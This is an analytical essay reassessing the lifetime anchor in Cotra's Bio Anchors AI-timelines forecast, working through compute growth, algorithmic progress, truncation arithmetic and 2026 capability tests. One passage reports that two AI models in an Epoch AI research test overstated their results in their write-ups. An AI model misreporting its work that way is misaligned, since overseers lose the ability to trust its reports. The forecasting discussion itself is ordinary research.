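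The argument is little evidence for or against the lifetime anchor. Its 1e35 FLOP is ten million times the anchor's median, so Kokotajlo could be entirely right about the 90% even if the anchor deserved no weight. The simulated brains come closest to the lifetime anchor. At the 1e17 FLOP/s he allows for each one, a full upbringing would take 1e26 FLOP, well within the anchor's range. But he assumes ten billion one-year runs, because nobody knows how to set up such a brain so that it learns, and the project would have to find the algorithm by brute-force search.

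Kokotajlo evidently also wrote a long comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, since it uses his idea of an AI-induced "point of no return". The commenter called the report the best thing written on the subject so far. Without singling out the lifetime anchor, the commenter argued that the distribution for 2020 should be "substantially to the left" and might shift further left faster than Cotra projected. The commenter wanted everyone, including people who thought data was the real bottleneck, to start from Cotra's framework and put in their own numbers.

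Kokotajlo later recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people must be starting with an intuition about the date and choosing parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. The objection is fair for the weights, since nobody has a formula for them, but weaker for the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers can measure.

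### Cotra's own revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the chance that it would arrive by 2030 at 15%. None of the main reasons she listed was about the lifetime anchor.

The most important was a lower bar for what a model would have to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon help automate the rest. Programming also has plenty of training data and quick feedback, so a model might accelerate AI research without first learning to pick up new skills as efficiently as a person. That made short horizons more plausible. She added a separate hypothesis for simply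 scaling up language models to around the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second.

She also corrected her estimate of what a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low, and accounted for the possibility that profits from early AI products would speed up research. All of this made cheap training runs more likely. She guessed there was about a 15% chance of training transformative AI for less than $10 billion.

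Cotra's forecast moved by ten years, but her main reason for doubting the lifetime anchor stayed the same. She had seen little evidence in those two years that machine learning was approaching human sample efficiency. Some people pointed to EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Cotra replied that the system spent those hours learning things a person would grasp in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds, such as that the paddle moves left and right. She would have been more impressed by a model that did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime.

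### The rate of algorithmic progress

Cotra had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The computation needed fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving every 16 months. Christiano's reading of an older survey of six other fields suggested halving times from 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose slower rates because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model that nobody has built.

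| Hypothesis | Requirement halves every | Improvement per year | Most it can improve after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 3.5 years | 1.22 times | 2 OOM |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 1.26 times | 2 OOM |
| Genome anchor | 3 years | 1.26 times | 3 OOM |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1.41 times | 3 OOM |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 1.41 times | 4 OOM |
| Evolution anchor | 2 years | 1.41 times | 5 OOM |

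The lifetime anchor's compute requirement falls more slowly than any other anchor's, and the limit on its total reduction is tied for the lowest. Its median falls from 1e28 FLOP in 2020 to 1e26 by 2100, which is still a hundred times the computation in a human upbringing.

In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traced most of the forecast's error to these rates. Alexander relied on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson's model had added the effect of AI on AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. The first row below follows from the other two.

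| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Effective compute is computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. This is partly because Cotra assumed slower progress than her evidence showed, but even the AlexNet trend was only about 1.7 times a year. Alexander's explanation is that matching a 2012 image model had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier work still had many.

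Growth rates matter so much because the gap in compute is so large. Getting from 1e23 FLOP to the equivalent of 1e35 takes about 22 years if growth is 3.6 times a year and about 12 years if it is 10.7 times. Lowering the requirement tenfold saves only about two years at the slower rate and one at the faster. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the median was 2030.

Alexander found that the choice of anchors hardly mattered by comparison. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a model that keeps only the medium-horizon hypothesis gives almost the same dates. That fits the calculation above for the lifetime anchor's effect on the median, but it understates the anchor's effect on the chance of very early arrival. Later forecasters mostly kept this part of the method. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both Davidson's model and Epoch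 AI's GATE set the training requirement as Cotra did and then added the automation of AI research.

Anyone who corrects the rate also has to reconsider Cotra's limits on total improvement. At the faster rate of threefold a year, the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon hypothesis would use up their 2 orders of magnitude in a little over four years, so by 2025 they could improve no further.

In a LessWrong reply the same month, one writer rejected Alexander's partial defence, arguing that a method deserves no credit for errors that cancel out. The writer gave the example of an economist whose growth forecast assigned a 10% probability to the return of Christ and another 10% to the arrival of helpful aliens. A prime minister would not be reassured to hear that the two cancelled out. The writer saw the evolution anchor, which mostly counts computation in worms, as a similar warning about the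 other anchors.

The reply's writer also credited much of the recent progress to test-time compute (letting a model work longer on each question), and considered this the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned would upset such forecasts. A commenter answered that the gain is limited because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

The reply is right that the cancellation doesn't show that the weights were right. A forecast can have a sensible median even when its lowest and highest anchors are both badly wrong, and then the median is no evidence that 5% was a good or bad weight. The corrected model's success is also weak evidence, because we won't know the true requirement until someone meets it.

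Another commenter doubted that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have fixed the forecast. The commenter suggested that if the 2020 report had arrived at a startlingly early date, social pressure might have led to changes in other parameters until the result sounded reasonable again. There is no direct evidence that this would have happened, but the weights would have been the easiest parameters to change, because Cotra set them by judgement.

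## What events since 2020 say about the weight

When Cotra set the weights, no published training run had used as much computation as a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Companies have since trained models with hundreds of times that much, which is a rough test of the low end of the lifetime anchor's range.

### The largest known run

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. That is 500 times the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. It is half the anchor's median before truncation, 1e27 FLOP, which was also the point where Cotra's truncation rule stopped removing probability, and a twentieth of the median after truncation, 1e28 FLOP.

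These comparisons are rough because companies seldom publish how much computation a run took, so Epoch AI often estimates it from the chips, the training time or the model's test scores. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses Epoch AI's database, even the best-supported estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the speculative ones by a factor of 31. An underestimate by a factor of three would put Grok 4 past 1e27. Somebody may also have trained a larger model without disclosing it.

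The bigger problem is that comparing raw computation ignores improvements in methods. The 5% applies to 2020 methods, but xAI trained Grok 4 with much later ones, which get more out of every FLOP. Matching Grok 4 with 2020 methods would have required a far larger training run.

Methods now matter so much that the size of a run is a poor guide to what the model can do. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it did not turn out markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP each, including some that pushed the frontier. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 covered this in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*,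 adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. (A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.)

### Converting to 2020 methods

Effective compute allows for the better algorithms. GPT-3 is a convenient starting point, because OpenAI trained it in 2020 and published its size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens come to:

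6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 ≈ 3e23 FLOP

(*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rounds this to 1e23.) On Epoch AI's figures, effective compute in the largest runs grows about 10.7 times a year. Six years of that gives:

3e23 × 10.7^6 ≈ 5e29 FLOP

So matching a leading 2026 model with GPT-3's methods would have taken roughly 5e29 FLOP, about 50 times the lifetime anchor's median after truncation.

The physical part of that growth, 3.6 times a year, would take training compute from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP to about 6.5e26 in six years, close to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate for frontier language models, 5 times a year since 2020. But starting from GPT-3, that rate would give nearly 5e27 by now, about ten times the largest known run, so the slower rate fits better here.

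The rest is algorithmic progress, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table converts a training run of Grok 4's size, assuming six years of progress at different rates.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over six years | What 5e26 FLOP is worth in 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5e26 FLOP |
| 1.3 times (Cotra and Davidson) | 5 | 2e27 FLOP |
| 1.7 times (the AlexNet trend) | 24 | 1e28 FLOP |
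| 3.0 times (Epoch AI's figures) | 730 | 4e29 FLOP |

At Cotra's rate, the largest run has only just passed the anchor's original median. At the AlexNet rate, it matches the median after truncation. It is far beyond both medians only at Epoch AI's rate.

Crediting six years of progress is probably too generous by Cotra's own definition. Her 2020 requirement already allows researchers two to five years to work on the problem, so the methods of 2022, and perhaps those of 2025, count as 2020 methods. That leaves one to four years of progress to credit. At threefold a year, Grok 4's computation is then equivalent to between 1.5e27 and 4e28 FLOP, a range that includes the anchor's median of 1e28. Her limit of 2 orders of magnitude on total improvement gives a similar maximum of 5e28.

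A single exchange rate may also not make sense. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little for small runs and a lot for large ones. In his invented example, one design saves 10% at 1e20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 1e25. The gain researchers measure therefore depends on the size of the run, and nobody has used 2020 methods at anything like 5e29 FLOP. A giant GPT-3 might never have learned some of what today's models learn from reinforcement learning, however much computation it got.

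The conversion is probably accurate to within a couple of orders of magnitude. That is precise enough here because the lifetime distribution has a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, though it would be too imprecise for most other purposes.

### Truncating a second time

Anyone can now repeat Cotra's truncation with better evidence, because companies have since done many of the training runs that they could afford in 2020 but had not yet done. The following is only an illustration. It uses the same normal curve as before and assumes that no model trained so far is transformative.

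Her first truncation left 65% of that curve. Removing everything below 5e29 FLOP leaves 30%, so the anchor loses a little over half of its remaining probability. Her actual distribution would lose more, because half of it was below 1e28 FLOP.

The size of the loss depends somewhat on the conversion. Assuming no algorithmic progress, the anchor loses 20%. It loses 28% at Cotra's rate and 36% at the AlexNet rate. With one to four years of credit at Epoch AI's rate, it loses between 25% and 43%.

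This version replaces the slope in Cotra's rule with a sharp cut-off. Her slope accounted for the gap between the $1 million companies had spent on a training run and the $10 billion they could have spent. Most of that gap has closed, and no company today could pay for a run 10,000 times larger than its last one. A sharp cut-off is still slightly too strict, because companies have tried only some of the models they could have trained with all that computation.

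The other hypotheses also lose probability. If each gets a curve of the same width, the short-horizon hypothesis loses about 30% of its probability, the genome anchor nearly 20% and the rest less. The lifetime anchor's weight then falls from 5% to a little under 3%. The change is modest, even though effective compute may have grown more than a millionfold in those six years, because Cotra made the distribution so wide.

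The long right tail remains after the second truncation, but it has little to do with childhood any more. The curve's median is now about 2e32 FLOP, which is more than the 1e31 at which Cotra put the short-horizon hypothesis and more than 100 million times the computation in a human upbringing. If somebody trained a transformative model with that much computation, it would be odd to treat the result as support for the idea that machines can learn about as efficiently as children.

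### Whether the models of 2026 count

The second truncation assumes that no model trained so far is transformative. This looks safe by Cotra's economic definition, because the world economy is still growing by only a few percent a year. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Their customers presumably get more value from the models than they pay for, but that revenue is a thousandth of $100 trillion a year, which is itself a low figure for what a transformative model would add. On this reading, companies have passed the anchor's median, nothing transformative has happened, and Cotra was right to give the anchor a small weight.

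The trouble with using economic growth as the test is that it arrives late. If the delay after a training run is as long as the four years Hobbhahn allowed for, the economy of 2026 is a test of the models of 2022. By the same conversion as before, those are worth only about:

3e23 × 10.7^2 ≈ 3e25 FLOP

Truncating the curve there instead of at 5e29 removes only about 9% of what the first truncation left. Much of the apparent evidence against the anchor disappears if the economy takes four years to respond.

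Some of the best models haven't reached the economy. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of how well its models predict text. 机器之心 reported that the charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

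Tests of the models don't have this delay, and some results are hard to reconcile with the idea that transformative AI is far away. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years.

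The case is stronger under the lower bar that Cotra adopted in 2022, when she decided that automating most AI research would be enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses almost exactly this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), with AI doing research probably causing most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

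Anyone persuaded by these results could reasonably conclude that Cotra put too little probability on small amounts of computation. A model that doubles the speed of AI research may be only a few steps from one that transforms the world economy.

However, the models still fail at important parts of research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models, with a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments, tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

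Other tests point the same way:

- METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff did not consider a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
- Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two best on its capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives the result, which is that none of them met the standard it expects of an employee.

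These failures are compatible with a 27-hour time horizon. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that those tasks are a narrow part of AI research. Developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a computer can check the answer, which covers much of programming and mathematics. This is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to show, as when a researcher chooses what to work on next. Cotra had this kind of difficulty in mind when she gave most of the weight to hypotheses with longer horizons.

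Judging by these tests, the 2026 models are not transformative even by the lower bar, though I am not certain this is true of the unreleased ones.

 The dispute about the anchor is then over how soon a transformative model will follow, and what its arrival would show.

An early arrival would give the lifetime anchor only limited support. If somebody trained a transformative model in 2028, two more years of growth at 10.7 times a year would raise the 2020-methods equivalent of its training compute from 5e29 to about 5e31 FLOP. That is close to the short-horizon median of 1e31 and thousands of times the lifetime anchor's 1e28. The less generous conversion, which doesn't count progress inside Cotra's window, gives between 2e29 and 5e30, which lies between the two medians. Either way, much of the evidence would favor the short-horizon hypothesis, which is a better description of how companies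 have trained language models than a child's upbringing is.

The lifetime anchor would gain the most weight if an existing model turned out to be transformative but its economic effects had not yet appeared. On the same illustrative curves, the anchor's weight would then rise from 5% to about 17%, compared with about 40% for the short-horizon hypothesis.

| Are any models trained by now transformative? | Lifetime anchor's weight |
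|---|---|
| No | A little under 3% |
| One chance in six | About 5% |
| Yes | About 17% |

A reader who thinks there is a one-in-six chance that such a model already exists should therefore leave the weight about where Cotra put it. One in six seems too high given how the models did on Epoch AI's tests, so events have probably lowered the weight slightly. This conclusion is tentative because the calculation relies on an uncertain exchange rate and on curves that only approximate Cotra's.

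### What companies found when they did spend

Cotra assumed that companies would already have paid for a much larger training run if it had been worth a great deal. Later spending is a check on that assumption. Epoch AI counted 11 models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP in 2020, and 81 by 2024. It estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computation in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It also reports that capital spending on AI across all companies is approaching $1 trillion a year.

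No company could have bought today's models in 2019 or 2020. With the methods of the time they would have taken about 5e29 FLOP, or $5 trillion at Cotra's prices. The models of early 2023 are a fairer test. Three years of growth from GPT-3 gives:

3e23 × 10.7^3 ≈ 4e26 FLOP

That much computation would cost $4 billion at Cotra's original prices, or about $400 million after her 2022 correction to how much computation a dollar bought. Several technology companies could have paid either amount out of cash. The models of that generation, including the ones behind ChatGPT, proved valuable enough to set off the spending that followed. Companies had not pursued a very large opportunity for several years, mostly because they didn't know it existed.

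This counts against the probabilities that Cotra's truncation rule implies, such as the 50% at $100 million. Companies that overlooked a product worth tens of billions of dollars a year could have overlooked a more valuable one too.

In fairness to Cotra, companies lacked more than the money for a final training run. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development, which covers experiments as well as final training runs, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in remarks quoted by Transformer that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and costly run. A company with $400 million to spend in 2019 would first have had to pay for years of experiments to find that algorithm.

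Cotra's continuity argument, that valuable models would come before a transformative one, has held up better. Since 2020 companies have increased the size of their training runs in steps, and revenue from each generation of models has helped to justify the next. Economic value has grown gradually and in roughly the order she expected, with no sudden jump from a cheap run.

Training runs since 2020 have also replaced some of Cotra's guesswork. The normal curve put about 29% of its probability between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, and she removed roughly half of that because of what she thought companies would have known and done. Companies have since trained models across nearly the whole range, using better methods than the ones she was asking about. If none of those models is transformative, almost all of that 29% should be removed, regardless of what investors believed in 2020.
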